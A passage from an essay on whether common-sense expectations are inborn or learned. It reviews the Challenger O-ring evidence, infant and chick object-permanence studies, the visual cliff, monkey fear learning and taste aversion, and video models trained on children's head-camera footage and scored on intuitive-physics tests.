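The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay because freezing weather was forecast. The worst gas leak they had seen past a ring had occurred on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he couldn't quantify his concern but knew that the cold was "away from goodness". NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the company's managers withdrew it. Boisjoly's unease resembled the clerk's, but he had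 to convince people who wanted proof that the launch was unsafe.

Better evidence was available. The engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and these had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. At 66°F or above, only three of 20 flights had damaged rings. At 63°F or below, all four did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be

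$$\frac{7\times6\times5\times4}{24\times23\times22\times21} \approx 0.3\%$$

The investigators already knew the outcome when they made this comparison, which makes the pattern look more obvious than it was that evening. But without the normal flights to compare them with, the engineers couldn't see how abnormal the cold ones were.

Individuals can make a similar mistake within minutes. Klein examined 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause, but in some cases the person had all the information and explained away each warning. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, he suggested showing people a list of everything they have explained away. Such a list might help the clerk if the director had begun to skip purchasing now and then, with a good excuse every time. It might not have been enough at NASA, where engineers had already documented and reviewed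 the damage to the rings. They would also have had to keep comparing the damage with the original design, in which any damage was a reason to stop.

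## Experiments on infants and animals before they have much experience

The firefighters, nurses and engineers already had decades of experience with objects and people when they were studied, so nobody can tell which of their expectations they were born with. Research on infants and newborn animals tests the lifetime version of the reduction claim more directly. Most of it is about physical objects and simple dangers, which are very different from fraudulent payments. But expecting a cup to stay where you put it is also common sense, and expectations like that are much easier to study in five-month-olds.

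### What infants expect of hidden objects

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants have to learn that things still exist when out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence. If you cover a toy with a cloth, an infant under about nine months won't lift the cloth to get it. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suggested that infants instead fail because getting the toy takes two actions in sequence, which young infants are generally bad at. The researchers therefore designed a test in which infants only had to look.

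Their method, violation of expectation, compares a subject's surprise at a possible event with its surprise at an impossible one, and uses looking time to measure surprise. They tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and 12 days. Each infant first watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a yellow box with red stars behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen kept going until it lay flat where the box should have been, then swung back to reveal the box intact. (The experimenters used a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen with no box behind it.)

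By then the infants had seen the full swing many times, while the shorter one was new. An infant who forgot about the box once it was hidden should have found the shorter swing more interesting. Instead, the infants looked longer at the full swing, which the box should have made impossible. This preference didn't appear in a control experiment, where the box stood to one side and couldn't block the screen. Baillargeon and her colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box is still there and that solid objects can't pass through each other. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) got the same result with 4½-month-olds and with those 3½-month-olds who had quickly lost interest in the first display.

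### Surprise or familiarity

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that the infants might simply have preferred the swing they already knew. Infants often prefer new things, but they can prefer a familiar one if they haven't finished taking it in. Let *L* be the general level of looking, *C*ₛ the effect of a change in the swing, *C*_b the effect of a change in whether there is a box, and *P* the effect of impossibility. The model adds each effect when it is present and subtracts it when it is absent, except that both test events introduced a box. Looking times are then

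$$\text{impossible event: } L - C_s + C_b + P$$

$$\text{possible event: } L + C_s + C_b - P$$

and the difference is 2(*P* − *C*ₛ). This is positive if impossibility surprises infants (*P* > 0), but also if they prefer the familiar swing (*C*ₛ < 0).

To separate the effect of impossibility from that of novelty or familiarity, Bogartz and his colleagues divided 36 infants into three groups, familiarised each with a different event, and tested them all on the same four. They found that novelty and familiarity, rather than impossibility, explained the looking times. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen the first display three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who had seen it seven times.

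This weakens the original study but doesn't refute it. If the infants looked longer because they liked the familiar swing, they should also have done so when the box stood to one side. In 2004 Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner left out the familiarisation, so the infants had no earlier display to prefer. Four-month-olds still looked longer when a wide object disappeared into a container too narrow for it.

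Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. They also looked 1.7 seconds longer at an expected event that was visually new than at the last showing of the display they were used to. The same conditions did not strengthen or weaken both effects. For example, in studies that showed the first display until infants were bored, the effect of visual novelty was larger, but the effect of unexpectedness was not. This suggests that surprise is not only a reaction to new sights.

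The effect of unexpectedness is small, at 0.29 standard deviations. One of Kunin's tests for publication bias suggested that studies with weak results were missing, but another found no sign of this. Other measures may also fail to show surprise. A 2025 study of the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds, *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, looked for a general response to unexpected events and found no clear evidence of one.

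Even if infants notice an impossible event, they may not be able to act on what they know. In 1997, Yuko Munakata and colleagues taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel or press a button to get a toy. The infants did this more often when they could see the toy through a transparent screen than when an opaque screen hid it, although the action was the same. So their trouble with hidden toys isn't only due to poor coordination. Munakata suggested that infants have a weak memory of the hidden object, which is enough for them to notice an impossible event but not enough to guide a search.

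By eleven months, infants act on surprise. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* describes an experiment in which Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed infants of this age a toy that seemed to break a physical rule, then let them play with it and with a new toy. These infants explored the first toy more than infants who had seen it behave normally. Those who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it, so both groups were checking what had been odd about it.

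### Core knowledge and the months before the test

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who worked with Baillargeon on the drawbridge study, explains such results by core knowledge, a small set of inborn systems, each for one kind of thing, such as objects, places, numbers, or people and animals that act for a purpose. On her account, the system for objects represents them as holding together, moving along continuous paths and not passing through one another, and people use it to learn the rest of what they know about objects.

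Part of Spelke's case is that some expectations come late. In 1992 she and her colleagues dropped a ball behind a screen. Four-month-olds looked longer if the ball seemed to have fallen through a shelf, but not if it seemed to have stopped in mid-air. Infants see things fall every day, so if they simply learned whatever they saw most, gravity should be among the first things they learn.

I don't find this decisive. An infant also sees many things that don't fall, such as lamps, birds and the mobile above the cot, but never sees one solid object pass through another. A learner that looks for rules without exceptions might therefore learn solidity first.

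The main difficulty is that a five-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand hours. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, say that the infant findings are compatible with early learning, unlearned knowledge, and unlearned knowledge that has to mature first. Some expectations seem to develop piece by piece. Susan Hespos and Baillargeon found in 2001 that infants notice at about 4½ months when a tall object disappears behind a screen too short to hide it, but don't notice the same problem with a short container until about 7½ months. A general understanding of height would cover both cases. Baillargeon thinks infants are born expecting objects to persist, and then learn which features matter in each kind of event.

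Tests on newborns haven't settled whether infants are born expecting the visible parts of a partly hidden object to be connected. When a rod moves back and forth behind a block that hides its middle, four-month-olds seem to see one rod. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues found that newborns responded as if they saw two separate pieces. But in 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues used a kind of motion that newborns can see more easily, and found that they responded as if they saw one rod. So the newborns in the 1990 study may have lacked the expectation, or they may have had it but not seen the motion well enough to apply it.

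### When a famous result fails to repeat

Most infant studies are small, and those that Kunin and her colleagues pooled averaged 25 infants each. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds sequences of syllables such as *ga ti ti*, then tested them on new syllables that followed either the same pattern (*wo fe fe*) or a different one (*wo fe wo*). In each of two experiments, 15 of the 16 infants listened longer to the different pattern, and in a third all 16 did. Textbook writers took this as evidence that infants of that age can learn abstract rules.

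*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in 30 laboratories, with 839 infants aged five to twelve months, 650 of whom gave usable results. The infants listened equally long to both patterns, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. The study used new syllables, suited to infants from many language backgrounds, so it wasn't an exact replication. It also didn't involve hidden objects. But it shows that a very consistent result from groups of 16 infants can disappear in a large sample.

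Another failed replication bears on whether people are born sensitive to cheating. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character struggling up a hill. One figure pushed it up and another pushed it down, and most infants later reached for the helper. They seemed to have a very early sense of who means well. A large study in many laboratories, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, found no such preference and concluded that the effect is weaker than people had thought, appears later, or doesn't exist. In 2026 *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did report a preference, but it tested older infants, used a different scene, and measured looking instead of reaching. The evidence from infants is therefore much weaker for an inborn sensitivity to cheating than for an inborn expectation about objects.

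### Chicks in virtual worlds

Researchers can control what chicks see from the time they hatch, which they cannot do with babies. Chicks suit this method, called controlled rearing, because they can walk soon after hatching and need little care. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test what a chick knows by hiding the object and watching where the chick goes.

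Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to carry them, still in the dark, to chambers with a screen at each end. For the first four days, the only object the eight chicks in experiment 1 saw was a red, three-lobed shape that moved around a virtual room and was never hidden. The researchers fed them grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as an object does.

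From the fifth day, two virtual panels rose from the floor whenever a chick approached the red shape. In some trials, the shape moved behind one of them. In others, a panel slid to the middle of the room and covered the shape, then slid back with the shape still hidden behind it. Wood and colleagues recorded which panel the chick stayed near for the next two minutes.

In experiment 2, eight new chicks saw an object disappear behind one of two panels thousands of times during their first four days. For four of them, it always reappeared from behind the same panel, while for the other four it always reappeared from behind the opposite one, as if it had teleported. The object's reappearance was equally predictable for both groups. In the test, the panels stayed up, so the chicks got no further evidence about where the object was.

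| What the chicks grew up with | What happened in the test | Chicks that preferred the panel where a persisting object would be |
|---|---|---|
| An object that nothing ever hid | It moved behind a panel | 8 of 8 |
| An object that nothing ever hid | A panel covered it and carried it aside | 7 of 8 |
| An object that reappeared where it had gone | It moved behind a panel | 4 of 4 |
| An object that reappeared on the other side | It moved behind a panel | 4 of 4 |

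These counts cover the first minute, after which the preference faded. The last row is the most surprising because the chicks acted as if objects move continuously, even though everything they had seen of hidden objects contradicted this. A learner that only predicted what it had seen would have gone to the opposite panel.

Each group had only four chicks. If each chick had been equally likely to prefer either panel, all four would have preferred the natural one in 1 case in 16. But Wood and colleagues ran an average of 1,661 trials with each chick in this experiment, and every chick's preference was far too consistent to be luck. The results are therefore good evidence about these chicks, but weaker evidence about chicks in general.

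Part of the table also has a simpler explanation. A chick that always goes to where it last saw its companion would pass three of the four tests without expecting anything to persist. It would fail the fourth, in which a panel carries the companion aside, because it last saw the companion in the middle of the room. Experiment 2 didn't include that test, so we don't know how the chicks from the teleporting world would have responded to it.

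Experience also matters. Wood and colleagues note that chicks in earlier experiments, who grew up with objects that visibly jumped about, were worse at finding hidden objects. All the chicks in the new experiments had watched an object move smoothly for days, so a defender of the lifetime version could say that they learned continuity from visible motion and applied it to hidden objects. But the chicks in the teleporting world also had thousands of examples of where hidden objects go, and they gave these no weight. Whatever made them trust visible motion more is an inductive bias, as Wood and colleagues say.

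They suggest that the bias comes from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before birth or hatching. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Brains also have a learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons according to the timing of their signals. In simulations, the waves and this rule together prepare a network for visual tasks. The bias might then become fixed when an early period of learning ends. On this view, chicks learn about objects from data that their own eyes produce before hatching.

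Wood and colleagues offer this as speculation and didn't manipulate retinal activity. If they are right, it becomes hard to say whether the chicks' bias is innate. The lifetime version, as usually meant, would still be false for this ability, because the waves aren't experience of the world. A genome that is far too small to list a brain's connections could nevertheless produce a useful training signal. (Engineers can try something similar with neural networks, including some that get only a chick's visual input.)

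Looking time may be a poor measure of expectations, even in chicks, which are good at finding hidden objects. In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) gave eight-day-old chicks a violation-of-expectation test like those for infants. When an object unexpectedly vanished from behind a screen, the chicks looked for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 12.7 when they had seen it leave. That difference could easily be due to chance. When an object unexpectedly appeared, they didn't look any longer, though they tended to use the left eye, with which birds often inspect new things.

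An inborn preference is also easy to overinterpret. Chicks that have never seen a face approach face-like patterns, and they prefer things that move by themselves. Versace, Schill and colleagues (2016), in *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects*, reasoned that chicks might also prefer solid objects to hollow ones, because animals have insides, but the chicks preferred the hollow ones. Further tests suggested that they liked the dark opening, a preference that had little to do with recognising living things.

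### Infants at the edge of a cliff

The best-known test of whether infants are born with a fear is the visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described in 1960. It is a glass table with a chequered surface just under the glass on one side and about a metre below it on the other. They put 36 infants aged six to 14 months on a board in the middle, and each infant's mother called from each side. Of the 27 who left the board, all crawled over the shallow side at least once and only three crawled over the deep side.

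Day-old chicks and goats, which had hardly had time to learn about falling, also avoided the deep side. So did rats raised in darkness. But kittens kept in darkness for their first 27 days walked onto either side, and needed about a week in the light to behave like other kittens. So an animal can have this caution almost from birth, but not every species necessarily does.

Human infants can't take the original test until they can crawl, so Joseph Campos and colleagues lowered younger ones onto the glass and measured their heart rate, which usually slows with interest and rises with fear. Infants who couldn't yet crawl had slower heartbeats over the deep side, so they could see the difference but didn't seem afraid of it. In 1992 Campos, Bennett Bertenthal and Rosanne Kermoian reported that infants of the same age who could crawl had faster heartbeats, and so did infants who couldn't crawl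 but had moved around in baby walkers.

Early crawlers might simply be more mature. To rule this out, Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues gave randomly chosen infants a small motorised cart to steer. They reported in 2013 that these infants' hearts later beat faster over the deep side, while the hearts of infants without a cart didn't. Dahl and colleagues think that infants who move around come to use the flow of scenery at the edges of their vision to keep their balance, and that they feel unsteady at a drop because there is suddenly much less of this flow. If that is correct, infants can become wary of heights without having a bad fall, just as the clerk can become wary of a fraud without having met one.

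Other researchers dispute that crawling teaches fear. Nancy Rader and colleagues found in 1980 that infants who began to crawl early were more likely to cross the deep side, and that some who avoided it when crawling went straight over it in a walker. They thought the caution depends mainly on maturation. In 2013, Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph replaced the glass with a real drop, with an experimenter ready to catch the infants. Experienced crawlers aged 12 months refused to go over it, but infants of the same age who had just learned to walk repeatedly stepped off the edge, which a general fear of heights should have prevented. Adolph thinks infants learn what their bodies can manage in a given posture, and points out that infants at an edge seldom look frightened.

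Another person's fear can also stop an infant from crossing a drop. In 1985 James Sorce and colleagues tested one-year-olds on a drop of about 30 centimetres, shallow enough to leave them unsure whether to cross. Of the 19 whose mothers smiled, 14 crossed, but none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did.

### Monkeys learning to fear snakes

Rhesus monkeys born in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, while those raised in laboratories mostly aren't. In 1984 Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues let young laboratory-raised monkeys watch their wild-born parents react to snakes, and five of the six became afraid themselves. They were still afraid three months later. So monkeys learn to fear snakes, and they can do so just by watching other monkeys.

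Cook and Mineka then asked whether monkeys would learn to fear any object this way. They edited videos so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. Each laboratory-raised monkey watched one of these videos over 12 sessions. Cook and Mineka reported in 1989 that the monkeys learned to fear the snake and the crocodile, but not the flowers or the rabbit.

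In 1990, Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys had trouble learning to fear flowers because flowers were harder to notice on a screen than snakes. They used the same pictures of snakes and flowers as signals in a puzzle about food. Monkeys learned equally fast with either, so their difficulty was specific to learning to fear flowers.

It is less clear what exactly they inherited. None of their ancestors had met a toy crocodile, and rhesus monkeys may be ready to fear a much broader class of things than snakes. An inherited readiness may also need some ordinary experience before it works. In 1993 Nobuo Masataka found that laboratory-raised squirrel monkeys feared snakes if their diet had included live insects, but not if they had eaten only fruit and prepared food. Someone who doubts the inherited readiness can also suggest that laboratory monkeys had already encountered harmless plants before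 the experiment.

There is some similar evidence in people. Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue reported in 2009 that infants looked longer at films of snakes while hearing a frightened voice than while hearing a happy one, which they didn't do with films of other animals. The infants didn't seem afraid of the snakes. The theory predicts that fears of snakes and spiders should be unusually hard to unlearn. Researchers have tested this by giving adults mild electric shocks while they look at pictures of these animals, but most of the experiments that Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed in 2018 didn't support the prediction.

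### Taste, illness and shock

Marcus's example of an inherited readiness is that animals blame illness on what they tasted. It comes from research by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. In 1966 they gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at every lick. Radiation or a drug then made some rats ill, while others got an electric shock. Later, Garcia and Koelling offered the rats sweetened water without the flash and click, or plain water with the flash and click.

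| What happened to the rats | Did they avoid the taste? | Did they avoid the light and noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Yes | No |
| Electric shock | No | Yes |

What the rats learned depended on how the cue matched the harm. If tastes were just more noticeable than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste. Garcia and colleagues also showed that rats could learn to avoid a taste when illness followed more than an hour later. Psychologists at the time generally believed that a delay of even a minute would make such learning very difficult.

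But the rats were adults and had eaten thousands of times. They might have learned from ordinary meals that what you taste affects your stomach, and that what you see and hear affects your skin. In 1982 Gretchen Gemberling and Michael Domjan tested this with one-day-old rats. They used the texture of the floor instead of light and noise, since newborn rats can't see or hear. The newborns also connected taste with illness and texture with shock, but not taste with shock or texture with illness, so they are unlikely to have learned this from meals.

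Species also differ in which cues they readily associate with illness, in a way that suits how they feed. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues made quail and rats ill after they had drunk water that was both blue and sour. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail, which find their food by sight, avoided blue water even more than sour water.

Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens even bred such a readiness into fruit flies, according to Versace and Vallortigara. They kept populations of flies for dozens of generations in conditions where either colour or smell reliably went with a nasty taste. Each population came to learn easily from the kind of cue that had been reliable for its ancestors, though no fly inherited an aversion to a particular colour or smell.

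A readiness to link tastes with sickness can also lead to mistakes. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that would make them sick. When she offered it again later, about 20% of them chose it, compared with about 70% of children who hadn't had the ice cream and the chemotherapy together. Some of the patients who avoided it were old enough to know that the drugs had made them sick.

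### An inborn fear and a readiness to learn one

An animal with an inborn response to a danger doesn't have to learn it. Fruit flies with no experience of wasps prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a substance in citrus peel that helps protect the eggs from parasitic wasps. An animal born with only a readiness to learn a fear doesn't show that fear until it has a relevant experience, but then it learns very quickly.

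One way to express the difference is to treat the animal as if it were weighing evidence. If it starts with some odds that a thing is dangerous, and each frightened companion is *r* times as likely when the thing really is dangerous, then after *n* such observations

$$\text{odds of danger} = \text{starting odds}\times r^{\,n}$$

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that *r* is 20 and that a monkey starts with odds of 1 to 10 for snakes and 1 to 10,000 for flowers. It fears neither at first. One frightened companion raises the odds for snakes to 2 to 1, but it takes four to raise the odds for flowers above even. A monkey with an inborn fear would start above even odds.

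The real monkeys don't quite fit this model. If each of the 12 sessions counted as a separate observation, the starting odds for flowers would have to be lower than about 1 in 4 quadrillion to leave a monkey unafraid at the end. Perhaps repeats of the same video count for very little. Or perhaps monkeys can learn this fear only for certain kinds of thing, rather than having a head start on those things in an otherwise general kind of learning.

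If the clerk had an inborn fear of secrecy, it should have bothered her as a child, before anyone warned her about it. If she had only a readiness to learn that fear, it would not show until a colleague told her about a fraud. Secrecy would then worry her far more than, say, a new typeface that the fraudster had also used. But ordinary learning could produce the same result, because she had heard for years about people who keep secrets for bad reasons. Cook and Mineka could separate this readiness from ordinary learning because their monkeys had never seen a snake, whereas it would be hard to find an adult who had never encountered secrecy.

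## Models trained on what a child or a chick sees

Experimenters can't keep a child from ever encountering secrecy, but they can give a child's experience to a model that didn't inherit a child's brain. Several groups have trained models on video from cameras worn on children's heads, or on simulations of what a newly hatched chick sees. Like the infant studies, most of these tests are about physical objects.

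### How much a child hears and sees

People who compare children with AI models disagree about which of them has more data, because they count different things.

One side compares how many words children and language models receive. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimated in 2023 that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 8 to 28 million by their fourth birthday. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 11 trillion words. By this count, the model had between 400,000 and 1.4 million times as much data as a four-year-old.

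The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, counted bytes instead. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that some two million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry about ten bytes a second:

$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times2{,}000{,}000\times10 \approx 1.2\times10^{15}\text{ bytes}$$

He estimated that a large language model is trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, so by this count the child has had more than 50 times as much data.

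Counting words favors the view that children must have inherited knowledge or a better way of learning, because they seem to learn so much from so little, while counting bytes favors the lifetime version, in which experience is rich enough to explain everything. Both counts are misleading. The word count leaves out everything a child does besides listen, and LeCun's byte count assigns the same 20 megabytes to a second spent staring at the ceiling as to a second spent watching a cup fall. The sentence "wet clothes dry in the sun" takes up 26 bytes, which the eyes deliver in about a millionth of a second, but it states something a child would need hours of watching to find out. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of LeCun's bytes and still grow up with common sense.

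Hours are a fairer measure for models that learn from video. The two main collections of children's video are SAYCam and BabyView. SAYCam, used in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025), comes from three children who wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. BabyView, used in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), has recordings from 34 children aged from about five months to five years. The table also includes V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta, for comparison.

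| Source of experience | Hours | Share of a four-year-old's waking life |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2's training video | 1,730,000 | 108 times as much |
| A four-year-old's waking life | 16,000 | 100% |
| BabyView, 34 children | 868 | 5% |
| SAYCam, three children | 472 | 3% |
| One BabyView child | 132 | 0.8% |

So the models with "a child's data" have in fact had a few weeks or months of it.

### How to measure surprise in a video model

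A video model can't look longer at an impossible event, but researchers can measure how wrong its predictions are. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) did this with V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

V-JEPA has two main parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns pieces of video into lists of numbers that describe them. In training, the researchers hide part of a video, and the predictor uses the rest to predict the description of the hidden part. The model needn't predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder described every video in the same way. To discourage this, the researchers take the descriptions to be predicted from a second encoder, a copy of the first that changes only slowly.

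After training, the researchers show V-JEPA the beginning of a clip and let it predict the description of what comes next. Its surprise is

$$E = \lVert\, p(f(\text{past})) - \bar f(\text{future})\,\rVert_1$$

where *f* is the encoder, *p* is the predictor, *f̄* is the slowly changing copy, and the bars mean that you add up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

Because a busy street is harder to predict than an empty room, the tests compare the model's surprise within pairs of clips that differ only in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side or never reappears. The model is right if *E* is higher for the impossible clip, and guessing would be right half the time.

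### V-JEPA's good and bad results

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA got 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It got only 66% on a second collection, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel, which uses films of real objects. Networks with the same design but no training were close to 50% on IntPhys, so V-JEPA had learned its expectations from video. A model that predicts pixels did hardly better than untrained networks. (For each model, the researchers chose the length of the opening part that gave the best score.)

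V-JEPA did best on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. On InfLevel, the version the researchers examined in detail scored 72% on object permanence but did no better than untrained networks on gravity or solidity. They point out that the gravity and solidity questions depend on something shown earlier in the video, and that V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds at a time.

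On GRASP, V-JEPA recognised violations of gravity 75% of the time but showed no clear gain on solidity. Spelke's four-month-olds seemed to show the opposite pattern. If that is because infants look for rules without exceptions, V-JEPA evidently learns differently. Garrido and colleagues suggest that it may have seen too few collisions and other contacts between objects, or that a learner has to handle objects itself to understand them.

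The researchers also trained V-JEPA on only 128 hours of online tutorials, and it still scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys. They take this as evidence that core knowledge needn't be built in. But the model went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. The videos were also tutorials, in which someone has pointed the camera at whatever matters. When the researchers trained V-JEPA only on short clips of people handling objects, it did hardly better than chance, so the choice of video matters a great deal.

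### A harder test, and a child's video

Several of the same researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses a video-game engine to create realistic scenes with shadows, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without bricks in the way, and either keeps going straight or changes direction. Going straight is possible without the bricks but impossible with them, so a model gains nothing by always rating one kind of movement as unlikely.

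People scored 96%. V-JEPA scored 54%, down from 98% on the original test, and V-JEPA 2, the best of the models, scored 58%. These scores are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Part of the difficulty is memory. The clips last about ten seconds, and models of this kind typically take in 16 to 32 frames at once. Sixteen frames spread over ten seconds give the model one frame every 0.6 seconds, so it misses much of the movement. If the frames are closer together, they cover less time, and the model may have no record of an object by the time the object should reappear. A person who could remember only three seconds would also fail this test, however well they understood that objects persist.

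Su and colleagues used IntPhys 2 to test a V-JEPA model that they had trained on the SAYCam children's video. They compared it with three others:

| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours | 52% |

They concluded that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that learners may also need information about their own movements. But the result tells us little about children's experience in particular. A model trained on nearly 4,000 times as much video did no better, so the child's video can't explain the poor result.

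The SAYCam model may also have had too little training. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, calculated from the training record stored with the released model that it had processed only about 260 hours of clips, so it can't have processed all 472 hours of its video even once. They trained a similar model on about 1,500 hours' worth of clips from BabyView and gave it easier tests. It stayed near 50% on one and reached the mid-50s on the original IntPhys, but the large version of V-JEPA had processed about 100 times as many clips. Neither model trained on children's video came close to the 30 years of repetition that Garrido and colleagues gave their model with 128 hours of video, so it is unclear whether the two models lacked the right experience or enough training on it.

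### A model that learns from one child

Aw and colleagues had much more success with a different kind of learner, the Zero-shot World Model. "Zero-shot" means that the model does a task without any examples of it.

In training, the model gets two frames of video, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. It sees the whole of the first frame but only a random 10% of the second, or about 102 of its 1,024 small square patches. It has to fill in the rest. Training adjusts the network to make

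$$\lVert \hat f_2 - f_2\rVert^2$$

as small as possible on average, where *f*₂ is the real second frame and *f̂*₂ is the model's guess.

If a hand pushes a cup across a table, the first frame shows what the cup looks like, but only the few visible patches of the second frame show how things have moved. To do well, the model has to combine the two, so it learns to treat appearance separately from motion. When the researchers hid equal shares of both frames instead, the model did substantially worse.

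Nobody tells the network what an object is. To find out what it has learned, the researchers make a small change to its input and compare its prediction with the one it made before:

$$\delta = \Psi(x_{\text{changed}}) - \Psi(x)$$

Here Ψ is the trained network and *x* is the original input. If you change the input so that one patch of the cup moves to the right, the model predicts that the rest of the cup moves too, while the table stays still. Whatever moves with the patch counts as part of the same object. The researchers use similar changes to track points from one frame to the next. With pictures from two side-by-side viewpoints, like those from two eyes, they can then work out which things are nearer.

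The model trained on BabyView judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. In following movement and finding the outlines of objects, it was competitive with specialised systems trained on labelled examples. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child, aged 9 to 30 months, did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings only once, roughly in the order they were made.

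For physics, Aw and colleagues made a new test, in which a hand moves one or two objects. The model has to predict, for example, whether a thing on top of another comes along when the hand pulls the lower one. The results for this test were roughly as follows:

| Learner | Trained on children's video | Trained on other, more varied video |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
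| V-JEPA 2 | Clearly lower | Close to 100% |

These scores don't contradict the failures on IntPhys 2. The physics test covers what happens in full view within a fraction of a second. It doesn't test object permanence, and a model that compares only two frames couldn't remember a ball behind a screen. The scoring is also lenient. The researchers tell the model where the hand ends up and count its prediction as right if it is closer to what really happened than the first frame is, so the model only has to do better than predicting that nothing moves.

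The table suggests that the poor results can't be blamed on the children's video alone or on V-JEPA 2 alone. V-JEPA 2 could do the task after training on other video, and another learner could do it after training on the children's video. However, V-JEPA 2 wasn't designed to answer such questions directly, so the researchers had to devise a way to get answers from it. They say that poor results don't prove that a model like this has learned nothing useful.

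In another experiment on movement, depth and outlines, they combined two ways of training their model with two ways of getting answers from it. The model did best with its original training and the small-changes method, and replacing either one made it do worse on every task.

This matters for the reduction claim because the researchers wrote the small-changes method themselves, and the model didn't learn it from the child's video. They suggest that evolution may have given children similar routines, which would be short enough to fit into the genome, and that children learn everything else. In their view, this counts against the idea that babies are born with extensive knowledge of objects. But a routine that treats whatever moves together as one object already contains part of what Spelke means by core knowledge, which includes the principle that objects hold together. Spelke could therefore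 call the routine inborn knowledge, though a defender of the lifetime version could call it a general way of learning.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Infants may look longer at an impossible event because they like a familiar movement, and a video model can also get the right answer for an irrelevant reason. Xu and Cai therefore marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible, and compared the model's surprise in that part of the picture with its surprise over the whole picture.

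A model can react strongly to an impossible event and still easily have a lower total error on the impossible clip than on the possible one. Suppose it makes predictions for 784 patches, and the event affects ten of them. If its error rises by 0.5 in each of those ten, the total rises by 5. If its error happens to be 0.01 lower in each of the other 774, the total falls by about 7.7. The total is then about 2.7 lower for the impossible clip, so the model seems less surprised by it.

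In one early version of the BabyView model, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. Only the local measure was right on 24 of these, and only the overall measure on the other 19. Each measure was right less than half the time, so this version had hardly learned the task. Where an object should have moved continuously, the SAYCam model was right about 80% of the time by the overall measure but only 54% by the local one. Most of its apparent success must have come from elsewhere in the picture.

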